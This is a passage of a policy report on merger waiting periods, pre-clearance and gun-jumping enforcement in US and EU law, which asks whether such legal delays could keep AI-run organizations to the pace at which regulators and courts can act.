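# Mandatory Waiting Periods and Pre-Clearance as Brakes on Fast-Acting Organizations

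## What are waiting periods and pre-clearance, and why consider them for AI-run organizations?

A waiting period is a time set by law that must pass between giving notice of an act and completing it. Pre-clearance is stricter because the act stays unlawful until an authority approves it. Governments apply both mainly to organizations, for acts such as merging, selling new medicines and issuing shares to the public.

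Two large American companies that agree to merge cannot combine immediately. The US *Hart-Scott-Rodino Act*, as reproduced by Applied Antitrust, forbids larger acquisitions of shares or assets until both sides have notified the government and a waiting period has expired. The wait is normally 30 days, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger review with the Department of Justice.

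Such a merger is a gated act, meaning that nobody may complete it until a waiting period ends or an authority approves it. The gate applies only to mergers above a reporting threshold, a size test that changes every year. The reviewing agency can end the wait sooner, which lawyers call early termination. It can also send a second request, a demand for more documents and data. The companies then cannot close until they have substantially complied and a further wait, typically 30 days, has passed. A buyer that takes control of the target or coordinates with it before the wait ends commits gun-jumping. If the agency does nothing, the wait expires at 11:59 p.m. on the thirtieth day, and the parties get no formal notice of clearance, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). The permission lapses if the parties don't close within one year of the end of the wait (FTC, 2017).

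### What the regulator's silence does

Rules that slow an organization down differ most in what happens when the regulator does not respond.

| Rule | Effect of silence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notify and wait | The act may go ahead when the time runs out | Two companies give notice of a merger and may close it after 30 days. |
| Prior approval | The act stays forbidden | A drug maker may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. |
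| Deemed approval | After a deadline, silence counts as consent | If a US town takes more than 60 days over a qualifying change to an existing cell tower, the law treats the silence as a yes. |
| Disclosure after the act | None, because the act is already complete | A buyer who passes 5% of a listed US company's voting shares generally has five business days to disclose it. |
| Cooling-off period | None, because the choice lies with the person who acted | A US customer who buys from a door-to-door seller can generally cancel within three business days. |
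| Technical delay | None, because no official takes part | The US stock exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), a delay that traders call a speed bump. |

Under both notify-and-wait and deemed approval, an organization may proceed if the regulator stays silent, but only deemed approval requires a decision in its favor. A US antitrust agency, which works under notify-and-wait, never approves a merger. If it objects, it has to get a court order, and without one the parties may close. Under deemed approval, the applicant needs an approval, and the law grants it if the official fails to decide.

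The default matters most when a regulator has more work than staff. Under notify and wait, an overloaded agency lets acts through without examining them. Under prior approval, it delays good and bad acts alike. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process. He fears that a surge of candidates designed with AI would overwhelm it. For AI itself, however, he favors giving government the power to block the release of dangerous models.

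### What the time is for

In merger control, the waiting period is mainly for review. Officials read the filing, question the companies and others in the industry, and decide whether to go to court. A delay can also give other people time to respond, as when shareholders learn that somebody is buying up their company and hold out for a better price. A cooling-off period gives the buyer time to reconsider after the salesman has left. The exchange's 350-microsecond delay, far too short for anyone to review or reconsider anything, removes the fastest traders' advantage by letting the exchange update its own prices before they can exploit the old ones.

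How long a wait needs to be depends on its purpose. A wait for review has to give officials enough time to handle their workload, while a wait meant to cancel a speed advantage only has to exceed the time gap between fast and slow actors. Allowing time to reconsider seems the weakest reason to delay an organization run by software. An AI system can re-examine a decision in seconds and will probably reach it again given the same information, so waiting a month helps only if a person or a new fact enters the process in the meantime.

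The state has reason to intervene before an act, rather than sue afterwards, when the act is hard to undo. Merged companies close duplicate plants, dismiss staff and read each other's customer files, and a judge who later orders a breakup cannot bring back the lost competitor. Suing afterwards is usually less burdensome, though, because harmless acts go ahead at once and only harmful ones take up a court's time.

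A little algebra makes the trade-off exact. Let *p* be the share of acts of some kind that are harmful, *q* the chance that a reviewer stops a harmful one, and *H* the harm it would do. Let *r* be the fraction of that harm which a court could later reverse or make good, and *c* the average cost of reviewing and delaying one act. Leaving aside harmless acts that the reviewer wrongly stops, review beforehand is worth its cost when

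*p* × *q* × (1 − *r*) × *H* > *c*.

If courts can repair nearly everything, *r* is close to 1 and the left side shrinks towards zero. An organization lowers *r* if it acts fast enough to resell what it bought, and sign a hundred further contracts that rely on the purchase, before a court hears the case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and argues that a slow, human-scale legal system cannot enforce the law against machine-speed AI systems or remedy what they do. That is too strong, since courts do freeze assets and award damages long after the event, but speed does make legal remedies less effective.

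The other variable to watch is *q*. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. This is usually a reason to act early, but it is also a reason to doubt early review, because an official who cannot yet see the harm will not stop it. A thirty-day wait will help only if that is long enough to learn something.

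### What counts as an AI-run organization

An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make and carry out most day-to-day operating decisions, such as what to buy, what to charge and whom to hire. It may well have human owners and directors.

Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, is a small example of an AI-run organization. An AI agent named Luna decides on inventory, prices and daily operations, and hires the employees (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, is considering a legal form for such businesses. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company"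 with a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. The bill defines an agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". As of mid-November 2026, no legislator had introduced it.

The Delaware scheme is itself a gate, because nobody could form such a company until a committee had approved the application. The committee would have 30 days to decide and could extend that once by up to 30 more, or by up to 60 if the applicant agreed. Such a deadline for a regulator is called a shot clock. The draft does not treat a missed deadline as approval, and a refused applicant could not appeal. The committee would approve a test lasting up to 24 months, but would not rule on each decision the agent made during it.

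Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and the chief executive of Norm Ai argued for the new form in Fortune (2026). They expect any attempt at prohibition to fail, and they want autonomous systems to have a legal identity so that there is a defined party to hold responsible and sue for damages. This is mostly an argument for liability after the act, which helps only to the extent that a court can repair the harm.

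Few existing companies would meet the definition, though many have handed part of the work to AI. On 3 December 2026, the professional services firm EY (2026) released a survey on trust in AI agents, conducted with Oxford Economics, of 1,754 senior business and government leaders. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% came from organizations where agents may make or approve major business decisions. Agents could start financial transactions at 21% of the organizations and conclude contracts at 19%. In the survey, 99% of respondents reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the previous year that needed intervention, though the survey did not measure severity. Only 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access.

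Other surveys differ on how much freedom companies give AI agents. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off and that 49% can audit every action. Yet in PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. Plumb (2026) describes two surveys of companies that deploy autonomous agents in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*. The share that allowed some changes to live software on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

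Part of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. In EY's survey, a single agent with authority to sign contracts is enough for a yes, even if people make every other decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million agent actions from late 2025 and early 2026. It found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and almost half were for software engineering. So agents with real authority are common, but organizations run by agents are still rare.

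### The argument for waits, and the doubt about it

A fixed waiting period reduces the speed advantage of an AI-run organization. Suppose that a conventional company spends 180 days planning and negotiating an acquisition, and that an AI-run company does the same work in one day. Without a wait, the AI-run company is 180 times as fast. With a 30-day wait, the two companies take 210 and 31 days, so the AI-run company is only about seven times as fast. However fast the software becomes, the acquisition still takes at least 30 days, unless the agency ends the wait early. During that time, officials can investigate and a judge can hear a request to stop the deal. A legal wait might therefore hold an AI-run organization to institutional tempo, the pace at which courts, regulators and legislatures can notice, decide and act, without any official having to understand how the AI works.

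The figures in the example are invented, but companies are starting to hand preparation over to AI agents. In EY's survey, among most respondents, 24% were willing to let agents handle regulatory filings without prior human approval. The share was 46% among respondents with monitoring, detection and recovery controls on most or all of their agents, but that group was only 6% of the sample, or about 105 people. As preparation time shrinks to hours, the statutory waiting period accounts for nearly all of the delay.

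There is also an economic reason for an external brake. Human firms slow down as they grow because managers must motivate and monitor people whose interests differ from the firm's. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) treats these obstacles as intrinsic to humans and not to AI. It draws on a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split. As AI lowers the cost of running different kinds of business within one firm, and different markets come to value similar capabilities, the economy can shift suddenly from many specialized firms to a few very large ones. If that is right, it makes sense to require waiting periods or pre-clearance for mergers.

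A one-month wait is long enough for an agency to act, and perhaps for a court that hears urgent motions, but not for a legislature. Amodei thinks Congress can take several years to act, and a wait that long would amount to a ban for most commercial purposes.

One could instead speed up the institutions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) foresees AI agents that watch for violations, issue citations and eventually choose which laws to enforce. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register of agents and a "legal interlock", software that blocks a regulated interaction from any copy of an agent that lacks its own entry. This amounts to prior approval with almost no delay, so a state could require permission without imposing a wait. But it would lose the time in which a person might notice something the register did not cover.

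The serious doubt about waiting periods and pre-clearance is that they apply to only some acts. Patibanda-Sanchez told Delaware's AI commission, as GovTech reported, that AI agents could be used to raise money or buy companies. Those acts do face such requirements, at least when the sums are large. But Luna's ordinary work in the San Francisco shop, setting prices and ordering stock, requires no notice to anyone, and an organization could do such things ten thousand times a day without triggering a waiting period.

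Whether an action is irreversible is a poor guide to how important it is. Only 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible, so lawmakers might find it manageable to require waiting periods or clearance for all such actions, but the category includes sending an email to a customer. Anthropic also examined each action separately and could not reconstruct how actions combined into longer sequences. This matters because a company can become very hard to dislodge through a long series of purchases, hires and price changes, each of which it could have reversed the next day.

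## What do antitrust agencies do during the merger waiting period?

A merger is one large act that is hard to undo, so a waiting period suits it better than it suits a series of small purchases and price changes. Before 1976, American companies could merge first and defend the deal in court later. Even when the government proved that a merger was unlawful, judges often would not break the company up again, according to the FTC and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. Supporters of a notification law compared breaking up a merged company to "trying to unscramble an omelet", a phrase that appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act so that officials could review mergers before they were completed.

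### From filing to court

The buyer and seller normally each file a form with both agencies. Whether they must file depends on the deal's value and, in some cases, the companies' size. From February 2025, the lowest value that could trigger a filing was $126.4 million. About 15–20% of American deals are reportable, according to an FTC analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service. The agencies generally may not disclose a filing, so customers and rivals learn of a deal only if the companies announce it or an investigator calls them.

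The waiting period starts once the filings are complete. It lasts 30 days, or 15 for a bankruptcy sale or a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers cash directly to a company's shareholders. Staff at both agencies read the forms, but only one agency investigates any given deal. The agencies agree on which one will do so, a step they call clearance, although it does not mean the merger is approved.

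If the investigators need more than the 30 days, the buyer can withdraw its filing and submit it again, which starts a new 30-day wait. It can do this once without paying a second fee if it refiles within two business days. Companies volunteer for the extra month because it may help them avoid a second request.

A second request often calls for terabytes of data. Complying can take three to six months or more, according to the law firm King & Spalding, and can cost millions of dollars in legal fees, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Significant Federal Merger Enforcement Developments*. The further 30-day wait starts only when both sides have substantially complied, meaning they have handed over essentially everything the agency asked for. In a cash tender offer, the further wait is 10 days and starts when the buyer has complied.

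The law therefore fixes only about 60 days of the delay. The rest is the time people need to find, check and deliver documents. If a company's AI systems could do that in a day, the total wait might be 61 days, and the agency would have the last 30 to read terabytes of material.

Agencies already guard against this kind of time pressure with timing agreements, in which the companies promise to wait longer than the statute requires before closing. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Antitrust Division Institutionalizes Quick Escalation to Front Office* identifies that promise as the government's main reason for making these agreements. The companies get more time to argue their case before officials decide whether to sue.

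In July 2026 the DOJ published a new model agreement that cuts the usual period after compliance from 90 days to 60, according to Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request*. Companies can also start by handing over the documents most likely to settle the matter. The DOJ says it may then close the case, narrow its demands or insist on all of them.

Even the shorter promise is twice the statutory 30 days. On 2 December 2026 the FTC sued to stop Cintas, which rents out work uniforms, from buying its rival UniFirst for $5.5 billion. Both companies had certified substantial compliance two months earlier (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260*). The statutory wait had presumably expired by the time the FTC sued, and a timing agreement would explain why the companies had not closed the deal.

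To block the merger, the agency must then ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, which keeps the companies apart until a full trial. The FTC also has its own administrative judges, but in 2026 it was shifting to challenging mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. Either agency can also challenge a merger after it has closed, but rarely does.

### Where 2,006 filings went

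In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), companies reported 2,006 deals, and the law allowed a second request in 1,944 of them. The agencies opened an initial investigation into 189 of those 1,944 deals (9.7%) and issued second requests in 41 (2.1%). The other 148 investigations ended without a second request.

The agencies give large deals far more attention than small ones. They investigated 10 of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion and issued second requests in four. Among the 195 deals worth $200–300 million, they investigated seven and issued no second requests. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, argued that Congress chose the 30-day period when filings were fewer and much simpler. A 2022 bill to extend the period to 120 days for most deals did not pass.

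The two agencies took action against 18 deals during the year, including two that the companies had not reported. The FTC sued over three and reached binding settlements in three, and the companies abandoned two others before it sued. The DOJ sued over two and settled two more when it filed its complaints. Companies abandoned another two after the DOJ questioned them and restructured four to meet its concerns. A full investigation takes most of a year, so many of these cases must have begun with filings from an earlier year, and the 18 are not all drawn from the 41.

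Only one of the five suits led a judge to stop a merger. Edwards Lifesciences had agreed to buy JenaValve for $945 million, which would have combined the only two companies running clinical trials of a device to treat a leaking heart valve. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, and the companies abandoned the deal. The FTC lost its case against GTCR, an investment firm that owned one maker of medical-device coatings and wanted to buy another, but the suit prompted the sale of part of the coatings business.

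The DOJ settled both of its suits. UnitedHealth agreed to sell at least 164 home health and hospice sites so it could buy its rival Amedisys, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise agreed to sell one business and license some software so it could buy Juniper Networks. The fifth suit, over Zillow's payment to Redfin to leave the market for advertising rental homes, was due for trial in late 2026.

The law firm Akin has built a dataset of full investigations from agency announcements and company disclosures going back to 1996. The dataset covers 78% of the second requests issued in fiscal 2024. According to Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), investigations that ended in 2025 with an agency announcement lasted 12.3 months on average, the longest in about 30 years, and those that ended without one lasted 11.1 months.

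Reviews have since become shorter. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* update gives averages of just under 10 months and about eight months for the first half of 2026. Akin estimates that companies should allow another five to seven months if the case goes to court. Deals that worry officials thus wait far longer than the statutory 30 days, and much of the extra time comes from the companies' own compliance work and promises.

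### Deals that nobody investigates

Nine in ten deals attract no investigation, and for these the wait is needed only until staff have read the forms. The agencies used to let many of them close before the 30 days were up, a practice called early termination. They suspended it in February 2021, and for four years almost every reported deal had to wait the full term. The figures below come from the FTC and DOJ.

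| Fiscal year | Deals requesting early termination | Granted | Share granted | Second requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 (yearly average) | 1,413 | 1,092 | 77% | 52 |
| 2021 | 2,124 | 417 | 20% | 66 |
| 2022 | 1,345 | 5 | 0.4% | 47 |
| 2023 | 780 | 0 | 0% | 37 |
| 2024 | 858 | 3 | 0.3% | 59 |
| 2025 | 911 | 265 | 29% | 41 |

The agencies resumed early termination in February 2025, more than four months into the fiscal year, so the 29% understates how often they now grant requests. If requests arrived in proportion to filings, the agencies granted somewhat over half of those made after the restart, which is still well below the old rate.

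The suspension offers a rough test of whether holding harmless deals for longer helps officials find harmful ones. If it did, second requests should have risen, but they averaged 52 a year in fiscal 2021–2024, the same as in the five years before. The comparison is loose because filings surged in 2021, the agencies changed leadership, and fiscal 2021 includes four months before the suspension. Still, it suggests that the number of full investigations depends more on how many the staff can run than on how long other deals wait.

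The number of grants doesn't measure what the suspension cost. Many large mergers have to wait anyway for a shareholder vote, financing or a foreign regulator, so the suspension probably cost them almost nothing. If one of the others would raise the companies' combined profits by $10 million a year, to take a hypothetical figure, each two-week delay would cost them about $380,000.

### The dispute over the filing form

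Early termination returned as part of a compromise. In October 2024 the FTC's commissioners voted unanimously for a much longer filing form. Two of them, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, had criticized an earlier draft, and they welcomed an agreement to resume considering early termination requests once the new form took effect, which it did on 10 February 2025.

The form provides most of the information staff have when they decide which deals to investigate. The 1978 version asked mainly for revenues, shareholdings and existing documents. The new one also required companies to explain why they were merging, describe where their products competed and who supplied whom, and name certain directors.

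The FTC estimated that the new form raised average preparation time from 37 hours to 105, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service gives 68 hours for the new form, but this is probably the increase rather than the total, since it is exactly the difference between the two figures.

Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters that some dealmakers rushed to file before the new form took effect. Reported deals fell from 213 in February 2025 to 75 in March, the lowest monthly number since May 2020.

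The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and on 12 February 2026 Judge Jeremy Kernodle in Texas voided the rule that had introduced the form. The statute lets the FTC demand information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a merger may break the antitrust laws. Kernodle read those words to require that the form's benefits reasonably outweigh its costs, which the government estimated at about $139 million a year.

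Judge Kernodle found the new form's benefits unproven. He wrote that the FTC had failed to "identify a single illegal merger in the forty-six year history" of the old form that the new one would have prevented (quoted in Morrison & Foerster, 2026). The FTC also claimed that better forms would save staff time. Kernodle replied that 92% of reported deals lead to no investigation or further request, so most companies would pay for the new form even though it could save staff time only on the other 8%.

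The FTC's *Appellants' Reply in Support of Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2026) argues that no case requires the FTC to name mergers it has missed before it updates a form, and that an agency may make rules to prevent harm that has not happened yet. It argues that having to find past violations would be so slow and expensive that it would practically rule out updates. It puts the average extra cost at $39,644 per party, or about 0.03% of the value of the smallest reportable deal, and says that low-risk deals required less additional information.

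Kernodle's test is hard to meet however good the new form is, because the agencies probably never investigated the harmful mergers that the old form failed to reveal, so nobody established that they were illegal. The FTC could still gather evidence by comparing prices before and after a sample of past mergers, then checking whether the new questions would have exposed the harmful ones. This would be slow, but it would give a court stronger evidence than the staff's view that the old form had become inadequate.

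The FTC's cost figures also have a weakness. The business groups complained that the figures covered only the direct work of filling in the form. The agency's lawyers replied that commenters had only speculated about delay. Yet once the form was in force, merger agreements typically allowed 15 to 30 business days for filing, up from 5 to 10, according to Akin. That adds two to four weeks before the 30-day wait starts. In the hypothetical merger above, two weeks of delay would cost nearly ten times the FTC's figure of $39,644. A company that prepared its filings with AI could probably avoid most of this delay.

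The FTC appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, and asked for a stay that would have kept the new form in force during the appeal. The court refused on 19 March 2026. Six days later, the agencies invited public comment on further changes. On 26 May, the court paused the appeal until 31 December 2026 to give the agencies time to write a new rule, according to Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026).

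According to Baker Botts, the agencies aim to publish a proposal by the end of the year and must file a status report with the court every 60 days. No proposal seems to have appeared by early December. The FTC must decide by January 2027 whether to pursue the appeal, and the old form could stay in use until 2028, according to A&O Shearman's *The HSR Rollercoaster*. A replacement may well be shorter than the 2024 version, since Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, has said he wanted deeper cuts to it, as Latham & Watkins' *HSR Update* (2026) notes.

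The agencies can still ask for the missing information in a voluntary request or a second request, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)* points out. The dispute is therefore about whether every company must answer these questions at the start or only the few that officials have already picked out.

### Selection, bargaining and deterrence

The clearest benefit of the waiting period is that it lets a limited staff look at some 2,000 large deals a year and concentrate on about 50 while the companies are still separate. How well the agencies choose those 50 is much less certain, because officials seldom re-examine the deals they let through.

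The wait also gives the agencies bargaining power. In 13 of the 18 actions in fiscal 2025, the companies settled, restructured or abandoned their deals without a contested lawsuit. While a second request is open, a company pays its lawyers, risks losing staff and customers who are unsure of its future, and may see its financing expire. Selling a few businesses to reach a settlement can therefore cost less than waiting another year.

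The agencies' power during the waiting period depends on whether the companies expect a lawsuit. A company that doesn't expect one can simply wait for the period to end. In 2024, suits and abandoned deals made up more than 82% of the agencies' announced outcomes, according to Akin. In 2025, under new leadership, the share was 37.5%, although the statutory waiting periods were the same. By July 2026, merger suits had stalled under a DOJ chief who opposes blocking deals (Sisco and Nylen, 2026, *Merger Suits Stall Under DOJ Boss Who Opposes Blocking Deals*).

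Deterrence is harder to measure. Nobody can count the mergers that companies drop before filing because their lawyers warn that the agencies would object. A low rate of lawsuits could mean that deterrence works, that few large mergers are harmful, or that the agencies miss many harmful ones.

The threat does not deter everyone. According to the FTC's complaint, Edwards Lifesciences completed its purchase of JC Medical 24 hours before it signed the agreement to buy JenaValve, and JC Medical was the next closest after JenaValve to approval for the same kind of heart valve device. The injunction stopped the JenaValve deal, but Edwards already owned JC Medical.

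## What happens to companies that act before the wait ends?

In July 2026, Edwards agreed to pay $10 million over its purchase of JC Medical, and Genesis MedTech, the other party to the deal, agreed to pay $2 million. The government accused them of structuring the deal to avoid the notice and waiting period, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC and DOJ Secure $12 Million Settlement for HSR Act Violations* (2026). Companies that file on time can still commit gun-jumping by combining too early, which can violate two laws.

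### What the law forbids and allows

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act forbids a buyer from taking beneficial ownership of the target before the waiting period ends. Beneficial ownership means having an owner's control or rewards, even without legal title. Officials look at who makes day-to-day decisions, who accepts or rejects contracts, who receives commercially sensitive data, and who bears the gains and losses. According to the National Law Review, they need not show that the conduct harmed anyone. The rule applies even if the companies do not compete.

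Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the general US ban on agreements that restrain trade, forbids competitors to coordinate on prices, output or customers. Companies that sign a merger agreement remain subject to this ban until the deal closes, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2014) in the Flakeboard case described below. The ban can therefore outlast the waiting period, and it also covers deals too small to report. Customers can sue under the Sherman Act for three times their losses, but only the government can sue over a violation of the waiting period.

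A buyer may still inspect the target's business and plan how to combine the two companies, as long as it doesn't begin combining them. It may also require the target to keep operating normally and to avoid steps that would seriously reduce its value.

Competitors can even exchange sensitive data if they restrict access to a group that lawyers call a clean team. The Federal Register's *United States of America v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC* (2025) reproduces a court order with typical conditions. Antitrust lawyers must supervise the exchange, and the recipients may use the data only to assess the deal or plan the integration. Nobody directly responsible for marketing, pricing or selling a competing product may see the data, and the recipient must delete it if the deal fails.

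### How XCL and Verdun took over EP Energy

That order settled the largest American case of early coordination so far. On 26 July 2021, Verdun Oil agreed to buy EP Energy, another crude oil producer, for about $1.4 billion. XCL Resources, which had the same managers as Verdun, would receive EP's operations in Utah's Uinta Basin, where XCL and EP competed. The companies settled without admitting the government's allegations, which rest largely on the companies' emails and the purchase agreement.

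On the afternoon of the signing, an EP executive asked XCL to confirm an instruction to "shut down all currently planned fracs until after the close". Fracs are the hydraulic fracturing jobs that bring a new well into production. XCL confirmed it, and the work stopped for about three weeks. EP resumed drilling around 17 August, after the companies realized the FTC would investigate the deal.

The purchase agreement also required EP to get approval for any operation costing more than $250,000, a low figure in the oil business. In practice EP asked about much smaller items, including gauges, and submitted proposals to hire field staff. XCL employees changed well designs and the choice of suppliers. EP sent the buyers daily reports on its production and sales.

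In Texas, where Verdun competed with EP, a Verdun employee contacted EP about its customers' prices two days after the signing. The employee used data that EP had supplied so the buyers could assess the deal. Verdun considered some of the prices too low and told EP to raise them, and EP did.

The pause in drilling contributed to a shortage of oil at EP in September and October 2021, when American oil prices were at multi-year highs. XCL supplied EP's customers from its own output or bought oil for them on the open market. Some customers began to deal directly with XCL. The government did not quantify any resulting price increase in its complaint, so the size of the harm to consumers is uncertain.

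The companies amended their agreement on 27 October to let EP run itself again, ending a violation that had lasted 94 days. The FTC allowed the purchase in March 2022 on condition that the companies sell all of EP's Utah operations, where XCL had halted drilling, to Crescent Energy.

The government sued in January 2025, more than three years after the violation ended. The maximum penalty was then $51,744 a day, according to the FTC and DOJ. Over 94 days, that comes to $4.86 million for each side, or $9.73 million in total if XCL and Verdun count as one payer. The companies agreed to pay $5,684,377, which is 58% of that total and about 0.4% of the purchase price. The government accepted less than the maximum partly because the settlement spared it a long investigation and trial, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) in the XCL case.

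The buyers and EP each paid half. By then Verdun owned EP, so the penalty on the target fell on the buyer's side too.

This was a record penalty for illegal early coordination. The previous case, against the venue company Legends Hospitality in August 2024, ended in a $3.5 million penalty. A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ Seeks Rare USD3.5 million “Gun Jumping” Penalty* notes that the government rarely brings such suits.

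### A closed mill and a European fine

In January 2014 Flakeboard agreed to buy three mills from SierraPine, a rival maker of wood panels, for about $107 million. It didn't want SierraPine's mill in Springfield, Oregon, and required SierraPine to close it. The agreement let SierraPine delay the closure until the antitrust waiting period ended, but a labor dispute threatened to make the plan public early. Flakeboard refused to drop the demand, and the mill closed permanently on 13 March, more than five months before the waiting period expired.

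SierraPine also gave Flakeboard a list of the mill's customers and what they bought, and told its sales staff to send those customers to Flakeboard. At Flakeboard's request, SierraPine delayed the announcement by a day so that Flakeboard's salespeople could prepare.

The companies abandoned the deal in September 2014 because the DOJ objected to its effect on another product. By then nearly all of the Springfield mill's workers had left, and the government considered reopening it impractical. Waiting periods are meant to prevent this kind of loss, but this one failed to do so even though the merger never happened.

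Under the Sherman Act, Flakeboard had to give up $1.15 million, its estimated profit from the mill's customers, a remedy called disgorgement. The buyer's group and SierraPine also paid $1.9 million each for acting before the waiting period ended, according to the Federal Register's *United States v. Flakeboard America Limited* (2014). The maximum was $3.568 million each, or $16,000 a day for 223 days, but the government gave the companies credit for volunteering evidence. The payments totaled $4.95 million, or 4.6% of the deal's value, a far larger share than XCL and Verdun paid.

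European fines can be much larger. Under EU law a company may not carry out a notifiable merger until the European Commission approves it, a rule known as the standstill obligation. In 2018 the Commission fined the telecom company Altice €124.5 million over its purchase of PT Portugal, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altices Gun-Jumping Violation* (2023). Half of the fine was for failing to notify the deal in time and half for exercising control before approval.

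The EU's courts upheld both fines but reduced the total by about €9 million, leaving it at more than twenty times the XCL penalty. A buyer can break the EU rule by holding veto rights that go beyond protecting the target's value, even if it never uses them, according to an analysis of the first judgment on the legal news site JD Supra.

### How officials find out

Internal documents are probably the most productive source of evidence that companies acted early. A second request brings in emails that the companies didn't expect outsiders to read, and investigators looking into one deal may come across another. The Edwards violation came to light this way, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtains record US$12 million penalty*. Officials also read the trade press and hear from competitors, customers and suppliers.

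Some companies report their own violations, and in fiscal 2025 the agencies received 31 late filings for deals that had already closed. The agencies generally seek no penalty for a first, honest failure to file if the company corrects it promptly. They sued for penalties three times that year, and only the XCL suit concerned a buyer taking control before the wait ended.

In the largest penalty of 2026, the investment firm KKR agreed in August to pay $250 million to settle claims that it broke filing rules in 16 deals. The DOJ had accused it of altering documents in eight of them, leaving out required documents in ten and not filing at all for two, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). Outlook Business' *KKR will pay $250 million to settle a US DOJ case* reports that the deals were worth more than $24.7 billion together, so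 this record penalty was about 1% of their value. There seem to have been no new American cases over early control in 2026.

Nobody knows what share of violations officials detect, because the undetected ones can't be counted. The share is probably low for deals that get no second request, which are nearly all reported deals, because officials have little reason to ask for internal emails in those cases.

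### When the penalty stops deterring

The maximum penalty has been $53,088 a day for each company since January 2025, and the law firm Akerman still gave that figure after the KKR settlement. Suppose that two companies treat it purely as a business cost. Let *G* be their gain from each day of acting early, and *F* the maximum daily penalty for both together, $106,176. Let *s* be the share of the maximum they end up paying and *d* the chance of detection. Over *n* days they gain *n* × *G* and expect to pay *n* × *d* × *s* × *F*. The number of days cancels out, and acting early pays when

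*G* > *d* × *s* × *F*.

If detection is certain and the companies pay the full penalty, acting early is profitable when it is worth more than $106,176 a day, or about $39 million a year. The table shows the deal size above which the penalty no longer deters, assuming that a merger raises the companies' combined yearly profits by 2% of the purchase price. The right-hand column assumes that the companies pay half the maximum penalty, a slightly smaller share than in the XCL and Flakeboard settlements.

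| Chance of detection | Companies pay the full maximum | Companies pay half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.94 billion | $969 million |
| 50% | $969 million | $484 million |
| 20% | $388 million | $194 million |
| 10% | $194 million | $97 million |

The last figure is below the 2025 reporting threshold of $126.4 million. If companies expect to pay half the maximum and have a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty alone would not deter gun-jumping in any reportable deal of average profitability. The 2% is invented, and doubling it would halve every deal size in the table.

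The calculation is too pessimistic for companies that combine openly, because customers and staff would notice at once. It fits quieter conduct better, such as sharing price data or approving the target's spending, although such conduct also captures less of the gain. Officials who discover the violation may still be deciding whether to challenge the merger. This may be the strongest deterrent, and the calculation leaves it out. The XCL case supports this, since drilling resumed once the companies expected an investigation, long before anyone threatened a penalty.

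Courts can order disgorgement or triple damages on top of the daily penalty. Disgorgement alone is a weak deterrent, because a company loses only what it gained and keeps the gain if nobody notices. Combined with the daily penalty, it changes the condition for a profitable violation to *G* > *d* × (*G* + *s* × *F*). This raises the deal sizes in the table by a quarter when the chance of detection is 20%, and doubles them when it is 50%. Triple damages are a stronger deterrent. If customers lose as much as the companies gain, paying three times that loss removes the expected profit once the chance of having to pay reaches one in three.

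The XCL and Flakeboard settlements also restricted the companies for ten years and required them to have compliance officers and give the government access to their records. The Flakeboard settlement bars the company from agreeing with a merger partner to close a competing plant while a deal is pending, unless the government approves in writing.

In the EU, fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to PYMNTS's *EU Court Upholds Altice Gun Jumping Fine*. A company with $10 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $1 billion there, while a full year of violation in the United States would cost it at most $19.4 million in daily penalties.

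### Companies whose AI agents set prices

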